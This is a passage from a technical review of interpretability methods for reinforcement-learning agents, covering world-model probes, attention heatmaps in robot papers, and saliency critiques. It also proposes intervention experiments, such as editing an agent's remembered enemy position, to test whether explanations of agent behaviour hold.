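Four of the five original agents were strong players, but no new policy trained in a frozen model learned to win. The table's results come from one training run per agent and 20 test games per policy. The pattern was similar across 26 Atari games, where the new policies scored lower in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. In Crazy Climber, the new STORM policy scored 0, while random play scores about 10,800. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of the Atari tests because of the computation required.

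Lu and colleagues also let an unrelated Pong player act inside each frozen model and watched the frames it generated. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND. TWISTER produced impossible bounces, Simulus reversed the ball's direction without cause, and STORM failed to respond to the player's actions. They chose an outside player because each agent's own policy had trained with its model and produced frames that looked consistent.

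Zhang's probe had recovered the ball's position from DIAMOND almost perfectly in Pong. The two studies used different copies of DIAMOND, but their results are compatible. Zhang probed the model on frames from the real game, which show where the ball is. In Lu and colleagues' test, the model had to continue from its own predictions, so an early mistake could carry over into later ones. A high probe score on real frames is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep track of the ball when it continues from its own predictions.

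Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can play well with such a model because new data from real play keeps correcting it, so the model only has to be right about situations close to those the agent is currently meeting. To test this, they stopped updating the world model at different points while the rest of the training continued. When they froze the models after the normal amount of training and then trained the policies for half as long again, DreamerV3 ended at −21.0 instead of 1.0, DIAMOND at 11.4 instead of 20.8, and TWISTER at 8.8 instead of 21.0. Simulus did slightly better with a frozen model and STORM hardly changed, so the explanation is right for some agents at most.

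Another possible cause is that the ball is too small to matter much in training, like the objects that vanished from Dreamer's reconstructions. Lu and colleagues added a penalty for the average error over the ball's pixels, so that the ball's size no longer reduced its influence. They retrained the models on a fixed set of recorded games, then trained a standard policy inside each model. The penalty raised the policy's score by 5.8 to 12.0 points for four of the models and made no difference for STORM. No policy came close to 21, and the best strength for the penalty varied between models. For Simulus, switching to games recorded by a different agent raised the score from −16.8 to 1.0 without the penalty, a larger effect than the penalty had.

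Of the five agents, only TWISTER and STORM have transformers as the core of their world models. Their policies take the world model's internal state as input, so attention to past frames can influence a move during real play. But a new policy learned nothing useful about Pong from STORM's world model. Even if an attention map accurately described how that model made its predictions, it would not show that the agent played well because those predictions were right.

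### Attention figures in robot systems

Recent robot papers often combine world models with attention figures. *World Tokens* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), *WorldGuide*, and *Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) all show heatmaps that fall on the objects a robot has to handle. These systems learned mainly from recorded robot behaviour. *World Tokens* and *WorldGuide* use the world model only during training, so their heatmaps come from policies that a world model helped to shape.

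| System | What the image heatmap shows | Measurement of the heatmap | Was the image attention altered to test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Tokens | Attention from learned tokens to image patches | Entropy, over one episode per task | No |
| WorldGuide | Attention from action tokens to image patches, with only the strongest part coloured | None | No |
| Semantic World Models | Attention from the words of a question to image patches, averaged, from one chosen layer | None | No |

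World Tokens has the best evidence of the three. The system condenses the camera images and the instruction into 256 learned tokens, and the part that controls the robot receives visual and language information only through them. During training, the same tokens help a video model predict what the camera will see next. Tang and colleagues compared this system with a version trained without the video model. On an 8-by-8 grid of patches, the average entropy of the attention was 3.29 bits with the video model and 5.22 without it, out of a maximum of 6. This is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 10 patches instead of 37.

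In the episode that Tang and colleagues illustrate, the sharper attention was on the cans the robot had to pick up, then moved to the basket once the robot had grasped one. They conclude that learning to predict video pushed the tokens towards information about how the scene changes. Entropy can't confirm this because it measures only how concentrated the attention is, and a map fixed on an empty corner of the table would score even lower. The figures also average only one episode for each of ten tasks. The module has 12 layers with 8 heads each, so the 256 tokens produce 24,576 separate maps at every step, and any single picture can show only a combination or a selection of them.

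The training experiments are more convincing about the value of prediction. On the longest tasks, the full system succeeded 97.0% of the time and the version without the video model 95.0%. When Tang and colleagues kept the video model but also let the controller read the original image and language features, success fell to 94.1%. These results suggest that prediction helps when the controller has to use the representation that prediction shapes. They don't show that the sharper attention caused the improvement. To test that, one could block the trained system's attention to the bright patches, then to the same number of dim ones, and compare how often the robot fails.

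WorldGuide's heatmaps give weak support to its claim that the background receives little attention. The main figure colours only the top 3% to 10% of the attention, so most of the attention could be spread over the table and walls without being visible. The paper nevertheless says its visualisations provide "high interpretability".

WorldGuide does include one test that alters attention, but it concerns attention over time. When training its world model to tell failures from successes, the method weights each frame by the attention it receives, averaged over all layers, heads and queries. In the last 15 or so frames before a failure, the weights rose to as much as 3.3 times what equal weighting would give, while in successful runs they stayed within 1.2 times that level. Replacing them with equal weights lowered the robot's success rate from 85.7% to 85.0% in standard scenes and from 86.1%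 to 84.6% in randomised ones. If each figure came from 50 attempts at each of 12 tasks, as in the paper's tests of other settings, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The paper's probe experiments are more careful than its heatmap analysis. The probes used the world model's predictions to classify whether a run would fail, and were tested on runs not used in training. Training the world model on matched pairs of successes and failures raised the probability that the probe ranked a random failed run above a random successful one from 0.81 to 0.87. A second probe, trained to tell early from late moments within successful runs, checked whether the model had simply become better at representing how far a run had progressed. Its score barely changed (0.87 before and 0.86 after). But the paper does not test whether the parts of the image that receive the most attention are the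 ones that contain the information used to predict failure.

The system in *Semantic World Models* is the only one of the three that uses its world model while the robot acts. The model receives an image, a planned series of actions and a question about the result, such as "Is the red moon touching the blue cube?" The robot then adjusts its plan to make the desired answer more likely. This raised average success on a set of block-pushing tasks from 14.4% to 81.6%, so the model's predictions were useful. The heatmaps show attention from the words of the question to the image. Berg and colleagues display the fourth layer, where the bright patches cover the objects named in the question. In later layers, the peg that pushes the blocks is also bright. They think this is because the model has to work out the effect of the actions.

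A model can attend to the objects named in a question without predicting anything. Berg and colleagues built their system from a model that had already learned to answer questions about still pictures, and matching the words "red moon" to a red moon is part of that task. When a question named three objects, the attention maps highlighted all three, although the training questions never named more than two. Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that the model kept its general abilities, but they don't report whether it answered those questions correctly.

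The peg is a better place to look for signs of prediction. A researcher could keep the image and the question the same and change only the planned actions, so that the peg would push a different block. If the later layers help work out the result, their attention should move to the block the peg would now push. Masking attention to that block should make the model's answers about it less accurate.

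## Testing explanations of behaviour by changing the world

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers in which researchers had used saliency maps to interpret game-playing agents. Further experiments supported only three of the claims. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour.

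The researchers changed the game in two of the three experiments. In Ms. Pacman, the maps suggested that the agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside that route. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. In the third experiment, they ran more games of Seaquest to check a suspicion that the agent did not understand its oxygen supply, and found that suffocation was the main cause of death.

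Six of the untested claims came from Mott and colleagues' paper, including those about the trip wires and the scanning of corridors for ghosts. Other claims would be hard to test. One is that an agent notices a diver but mistakes it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would disprove this.

### Claims that an experiment can contradict

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every such claim in the same form:

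$$\{\text{concept}\}\text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned }\{\text{representation}\}\text{ resulting in }\{\text{behaviour}\}$$

In the walled room, someone might claim that the enemy is salient, that the agent has therefore learned to represent where the enemy is, and that it takes the other corridor as a result. An experiment can contradict each part of this claim.

Atrey and colleagues also recommend changing the game itself. Blurring a patch changes only the picture, and it can produce an image unlike any the network has processed. Mirroring the board changes the game but preserves the fact of interest, such as a gap in a wall of bricks. Some changes, such as moving the player, are too crude because they alter several relevant things at once. The researchers used ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object.

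The first experiment tested a well-known explanation from Breakout, that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. A player can knock a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball through it to the top layers, and saliency maps often light up at the tunnel. If the explanation is right, the brightness should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. Instead, shifting the bricks left weakened it and shifting them right strengthened it. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The experiment measured only brightness, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in one part of the wall. Testing the behaviour would mean counting how often the paddle sends the ball towards the moved tunnel.

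The next case is Amidar, a maze game in which the player covers passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to tell how far it is along a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 games of each for 1,000 steps. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency.

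| What the display showed | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A score that returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| A new random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| A countdown from 3,000 | 0.119 |
| One fixed number | 0.041 |

Every change reduced the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so the score display did affect its behaviour. Yet the saliency of the score rose and fell almost exactly as it did in the normal game. The map correctly marked the score as important, but did not show how the agent used it or when the agent would fail.

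Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but in their detailed results only the correlation for the fixed number was insignificant. The significance of the others means little, though, because the calculation treats about 1,000 neighbouring time steps as independent. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero after an early death, which could by itself produce a correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation, so their main conclusion stands.

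In the last case, enemies in Amidar seemed brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player, as if the agent were watching for collisions. Atrey and colleagues measured the relation between distance and brightness in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies nearer and further away. A negative number in the table means that nearer enemies were brighter. Object saliency measures the effect of hiding a whole object.

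| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, ordinary play | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

In ordinary play, perturbation saliency maps showed all five enemies somewhat brighter when they were near, so Atrey and colleagues go too far in reporting no relation between distance and saliency by any method. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only a weak relation remained, for enemy 1. No one could have discovered this from the maps alone. Something else about the moments when enemies were near, such as where in the maze they occurred, may have made the enemies bright in ordinary play. Atrey and colleagues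 conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but cannot establish them.

### Relevance added up by object

Beylier and colleagues obtained a more favourable result by comparing many agents on the same frames. What they call attention is relevance, which they compute by starting from the network's output and working backwards through the layers. At each layer, the method divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same. At the input, they add up the relevance of all the pixels that belong to each object $o$:

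$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\,R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $X$ is a set of 50 inputs, and $S$ contains the units in the last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of the relevance. $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $R_o^{(k)}$ is the share of that unit's relevance that falls on the object. Suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, with 50% of the first unit's relevance and 75% of the second's falling on the bricks. The bricks then score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60, or 60%.

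In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN placed about that share of their attention on the bricks, while agents trained with A2C and PPO placed only about 20% there. Beylier and colleagues then recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score and the upper wall, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The experiment used ten agents per algorithm, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual network.

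In a further experiment, changing one training setting in DQN changed both the profile and the weakness, which strengthens the link between them. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a store of past experience, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play. Enlarging the store raised the relevance of the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small stores coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was less clear in QR-DQN, and each average covered only three agents.

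In a version of Pong with two balls, the agents' relevance profiles matched which ball they chased. One group earned reward only from the first ball, and another could also earn it from the second. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, each group usually went for the ball with the higher relevance, and swapping the colours made no difference. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward could have shaped the profile and the preference separately. Stronger evidence comes from the agents with no reward for the second ball, which still gave it some relevance and sometimes played it. Nobody could have predicted this from the reward alone.

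The evidence from a simulated arm is weaker. The arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres gave the buttons more relevance than agents trained with fixed ones. Beylier and colleagues suggest that with fixed buttons an agent can rely on the feel of its own joints, as in muscle memory. But the agents with moving buttons had hardly learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, and the difference in relevance was inconclusive under a second saliency method. Moving the buttons after an agent had trained with fixed ones would test the explanation directly. If the agent relied on muscle memory, it would press where the button used to be.

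These results are compatible with those from Amidar, because Atrey and colleagues asked whether saliency changed along with a single agent's behaviour, while Beylier and colleagues asked whether agents with different profiles behaved differently. A profile may indicate fairly well which agents depend on bricks without showing when one of them is about to fail.

The profiles also depend on a list of objects that the researcher chooses beforehand, which leaves out relations such as the distance between two objects, or their speeds. An object's size can also affect its relevance. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its relevance was higher before the agent had learned anything. Comparing one object across agents is therefore safer than comparing a ball with a wall. For A2C and PPO, the last hidden layer serves both the policy and the value estimate, so the profile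 can't show which of the two an object affects. The measure of robustness used only ten games at each check.

### When the object is out of view

Both studies used agents without a learned world model, and an object could affect their moves only through the frames they were receiving. But Sahni and Isbell's agent predicts what it cannot see, and it kept track of an avatar it had stopped looking at. Such an agent's move may depend on an enemy outside its window, which experimenters cannot blur or recolour because it does not appear in the input.

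Beylier and colleagues' method excludes this case because every frame in their set must show all the listed objects without overlap. Atrey and colleagues' template also needs to change, since it begins with a salient concept. For an agent with a world model, the claim should begin with the internal state, as in "the state contains the enemy's predicted position, and as a result the avatar takes the other corridor." Heat over the enemy may or may not accompany this.

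Atrey and colleagues also warn that their method would work badly for recurrent agents if a researcher intervened repeatedly, because such agents can remember earlier interventions. For example, an enemy that jumps at every step would soon fill the agent's memory with impossible movements. It is better to make one change and then restart from a saved copy.

Erasing an agent's memory can show that the agent needs it, but not which remembered thing affects which move. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested VPT, a Minecraft agent whose transformer has a memory of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. VPT learned from videos of people playing and then from reward, and it has no separate world model. When its memory was reset at every step, it barely managed to chop one log and could not craft anything, so memory is clearly essential to its play.

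### Memory that changes a move and memory that guides it

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) designed a sharper test for robots in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. In the Put Back task, a robot lifts a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. The researchers prepared pairs of histories in which the block came from different trays but the robot's current observations ended up identical. They gave the same frozen policy each memory in turn, with the same random numbers, and recorded its next movements. In a second task, Swap, the robot had to choose an empty tray for a block.

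| Result | Put Back | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of histories | 64 | 24 |
| Pairs in which the memory changed the movement | 64 | 24 |
| Choices that suited the memory | 72.9% | 50% |
| Pairs with the right choice for both memories in every repeat | 20 | 0 |

In Swap, the robot moved slightly differently with each memory but always chose the same tray. That tray was correct for only one of the two histories, so the robot scored 50%. A researcher who measured only whether the movement changed would have concluded that the robot used its memory in every pair.

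Memory had a stronger effect over a longer period. In Put Back, Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot's whole stored history with one from an episode with the opposite target. All 48 continuations then went to the wrong tray, the one the new history implied, and a second robot policy gave the same result. When they rebuilt each robot's own history, it succeeded in 47 or 48 of 48 continuations. The effect could take time to appear. Early in the task, the robot's immediate movements favoured neither tray, but all 24 continuations with each history later went to the tray that history implied.

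Because a tray stays where it is, a robot can pass this test by remembering its location, but an agent would have to make predictions to pass a similar test in the walled room.

### A fork with an unseen enemy

Suppose the avatar stands at a fork where two equally long corridors lead to the goal, and an enemy moves along a passage that crosses both. Consider two histories in which the agent last saw the enemy halfway between the corridors, moving left in one and right in the other. The window has since been elsewhere, and the current view is the same in both histories. By the time the avatar reaches the passage, the enemy will be crossing the left corridor in the first history and the right corridor in the second. Remembering only the enemy's last position does not help the agent choose a corridor, because that position is the same in both histories.

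The researcher saves the simulator, the memory map and the state of the random-number generator, then resumes the episode from that point several times. *Do-JEPA* (2026) uses the same technique to study actions in world models. Two runs from one saved state differ only in the action, so any difference between the futures comes from that action. Here, the researcher tests every combination of real and remembered direction. The table shows which corridor each of three agents would take.

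| Real enemy | Remembered enemy | Agent that relies on its memory | Agent with a hidden source of information | Agent that always goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving left | Moving left | Right, safe | Right, safe | Left, hit |
| Moving left | Moving right | Left, hit | Right, safe | Left, hit |
| Moving right | Moving left | Right, hit | Left, safe | Left, safe |
| Moving right | Moving right | Left, safe | Left, safe | Left, safe |

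The agent that relies on its memory of an enemy gets hit exactly when that memory is wrong. Those collisions are the best evidence in the table, because we would not expect an agent that ignored the memory to make that mistake.

### Moving the real enemy

If the researcher changes only the real enemy, outside the window, the next move and the heatmap cannot change, because they depend on the internal state and the current glimpse, which are the same as before. In Atrey and colleagues' experiments, an unchanged response to a moved object counts against the explanation, but here the same result only confirms that the experiment works. If the next move did change, the agent must have received information about the enemy in some way the researcher had overlooked.

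If the avatar later avoids the corridor where the enemy would have been, it is acting on something it stored earlier. If the window then lands on the predicted position and shows bare floor, the surprise should be large. An agent that models the enemy should then stop avoiding that spot, and its heatmap may spread to other places where the enemy could be. If the avatar still detours around the corridor just after seeing that it is empty, habit explains the detour better than prediction does.

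An agent could take the correct detour without tracking anything if it had learned a simple rule, such as going right whenever it sees an enemy moving left. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) tests 30 artificial agents for object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of view. The agents include similar cases, called "fraudsters", whose sophisticated behaviour only looks like object permanence.

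A longer wait would expose this rule in the room. Suppose the researcher holds the avatar at the fork until the enemy has bounced off the left wall and will reach the right corridor at the same time as the avatar. The correct choice switches from right to left, but the simple rule still gives right. An agent that switches at the correct time has kept track of the enemy through a bounce it never saw. An agent that fails might still predict well over shorter periods, so the researcher should vary the wait.

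### Editing the remembered enemy

The opposite experiment changes the memory and leaves the room alone. The safest first step is to replace the whole memory map with the one from the other history, because a map built from a real sequence of glimpses is internally consistent. If the avatar switches corridors, its choice depends on something in the map that differs between the histories. If replacing only the cells around the enemy then has the same effect, those cells contain the relevant information.

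*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes experiments that changed first an agent's whole memory and then only part of it. Agents that started an episode with an empty memory typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution. Giving them the memory from the end of a successful run cut this to about 50. When the researchers randomised only the components of that memory that their analysis had picked out as most important, the time went back to about 250.

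The effects of narrow edits need to be compared with those of irrelevant ones. Bush and colleagues did this with a Sokoban agent that also has a memory laid out like its board. They altered the memory at chosen squares so that the agent would take a long route instead of a short one. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, while random edits of similar size worked in 28% to 34%. When the edits were meant to change the route of a box, the chosen edits worked in 56% to 81% of attempts and the random ones in 4% to 32%. In the room, a suitable comparison would be an equally large edit to cells that contain only floor.

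Bush and colleagues repeated part of their edit at every step. For a world model, a single edit is more informative because the researcher can then check whether the model carries it forward. *Compact but Moving* (2026) examines whether a correction to a recurrent world model's internal state stays effective as the model runs on alone. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* likewise looks for edits that start and sustain a different predicted future. If the researcher reverses the remembered enemy's direction, the step module should move the enemy the other way in later reconstructions and leave the walls and goal in place. If the edited enemy fades after two steps, an unchanged route would be only weak evidence that the enemy doesn't affect the route.

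Researchers can also use the edit to compare the heatmap directly with the move, because the glimpse agent and the acting agent use the same memory.

| Heatmap after the edit | Avatar's route after the edit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the edited enemy | Avoids the edited enemy | Looking and moving both depend on the stored position |
| Stays the same | Avoids the edited enemy | The route depends on an enemy that the heatmap does not reveal |
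| Follows the edited enemy | Stays the same | The agent would check the enemy, but this route does not depend on it |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither uses the position here, or the edit failed |
| Either | Changes, but does not avoid the edited enemy | The edit disturbs the route without guiding it |

The second row would be the clearest case of a heatmap that fails to explain a move. This could easily happen with an agent that seeks surprise and predicts the enemy well.

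When an intervention doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the researcher has to be cautious, because the agent may still use the information that was altered. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that moved through a grid. Probes could read task information from its internal state. But when the researchers replaced parts of that state, one layer at a time, with values from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the chosen move never changed in 456 attempts. They suggest that the information is spread over many layers, so the untouched layers still supply the old position. Exchanging the whole memory map guards against this problem. If the avatar still took the same route after that exchange, at a fork where the enemy's position mattered, the stored position probably had no influence on the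 choice.

An edit can also correct a mistake. Suppose the avatar walks into an enemy that its memory had put in the wrong corridor. The researcher could correct the enemy's position in the map and rerun the episode from the fork. If the avatar now avoids the enemy, the fault lay in the memory. If it still walks into the enemy, the acting agent may be unable to use the position. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) made a similar correction in agents that kept false beliefs after observations had contradicted them. Adding a description of the true state to the agents' history corrected their beliefs, as measured by a probe, and raised their success rate. Because this description was new input, the result doesn't show what editing the existing memory would do.

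### Blocking a glimpse

Blocking a glimpse of the enemy leaves both the enemy and the agent's existing memory of it unchanged. *Do-JEPA*, in discussing a model that learns by hiding objects, similarly notes that hiding an object changes what the model sees but not the world. For example, if the enemy has bounced off an unseen wall, blocking the next glimpse keeps the agent from finding out, but the enemy still comes down the corridor.

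Blocking the window by covering it with grey would make the agent record a grey object there. The researcher can instead skip the write by setting the mask $C_t$ to zero everywhere for one step, so that the map keeps its own prediction. This is a fairly mild disturbance, since most of the map already gets no new observation at each step.

If the avatar takes the same route with and without the glimpse, the agent did not need what the glimpse would have revealed. Its prediction may already have been right, or the enemy may have been irrelevant to the route. Moving the enemy in the agent's memory can separate these explanations, because it should change the route only in the first case. If the avatar walks into the enemy only when the glimpse is missing, the glimpse supplied information that the memory lacked.

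Blocking glimpses over many episodes would also test the heatmap. The researcher could block a fixed number of glimpses at the hottest places in some runs, and the same number at cooler places that the agent also chose in others. A larger loss of reward in the first set of runs would show that heat marks places where the agent needs to look to play well. In Sahni and Isbell's gridworld, the losses might not differ, since agents with much worse reconstructions earned about the same reward. Heat there could accurately indicate expected error and still explain little about how the agent plays.

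To test how long the agent's memory of the enemy guides its behaviour, the researcher could keep the window away from the enemy for 5, 10 or 20 steps before the avatar reaches the fork, and record how often it chooses the safe corridor. If its choices become no better than chance after 10 steps, the stored position of the enemy no longer helps it choose by then, even if a probe can still find a trace of that position.

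### Choosing the moment and counting the results

All these tests have to be run when the agent could reasonably choose either of two actions. Jucys and colleagues switched off single numbers in VPT's attention, one at a time, while it attacked a villager. The changes had a noticeable effect only when the agent was uncertain, not when its probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%. Editing the agent's memory of the enemy could likewise have no noticeable effect if one corridor were much shorter than the other, so the fork should offer two routes that the agent takes about equally often when no enemy is present.

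Single episodes can also mislead. The first time Jucys and colleagues tried one experiment, VPT picked up logs it could have used for crafting and threw them away. It took more than 500 further episodes for this to happen again. They also found that VPT attacks a villager who stands still under tree leaves, apparently mistaking the brown clothes for a trunk. It killed the villager in about 30% of episodes, so someone who watched only two episodes would have about an even chance of missing this behaviour.

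Comparing the probabilities of the possible moves, instead of one sampled move, removes much of this randomness. Using the same random numbers in both runs also helps. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a physical robot, changing the random numbers altered the movement almost nine times as much as changing the memory did.

The number of forks matters more than the number of repeats at each one. An agent that chose corridors at random would avoid the remembered enemy in both histories at one fork in four. With 20 independent forks, it would do so at 10 or more about 1.4% of the time. A score of 10 would be good evidence that memory has some influence, but the agent would still fail at half the forks. The researcher would also need to repeat the test on separately trained agents. Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat because they studied only one trained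 copy of VPT.
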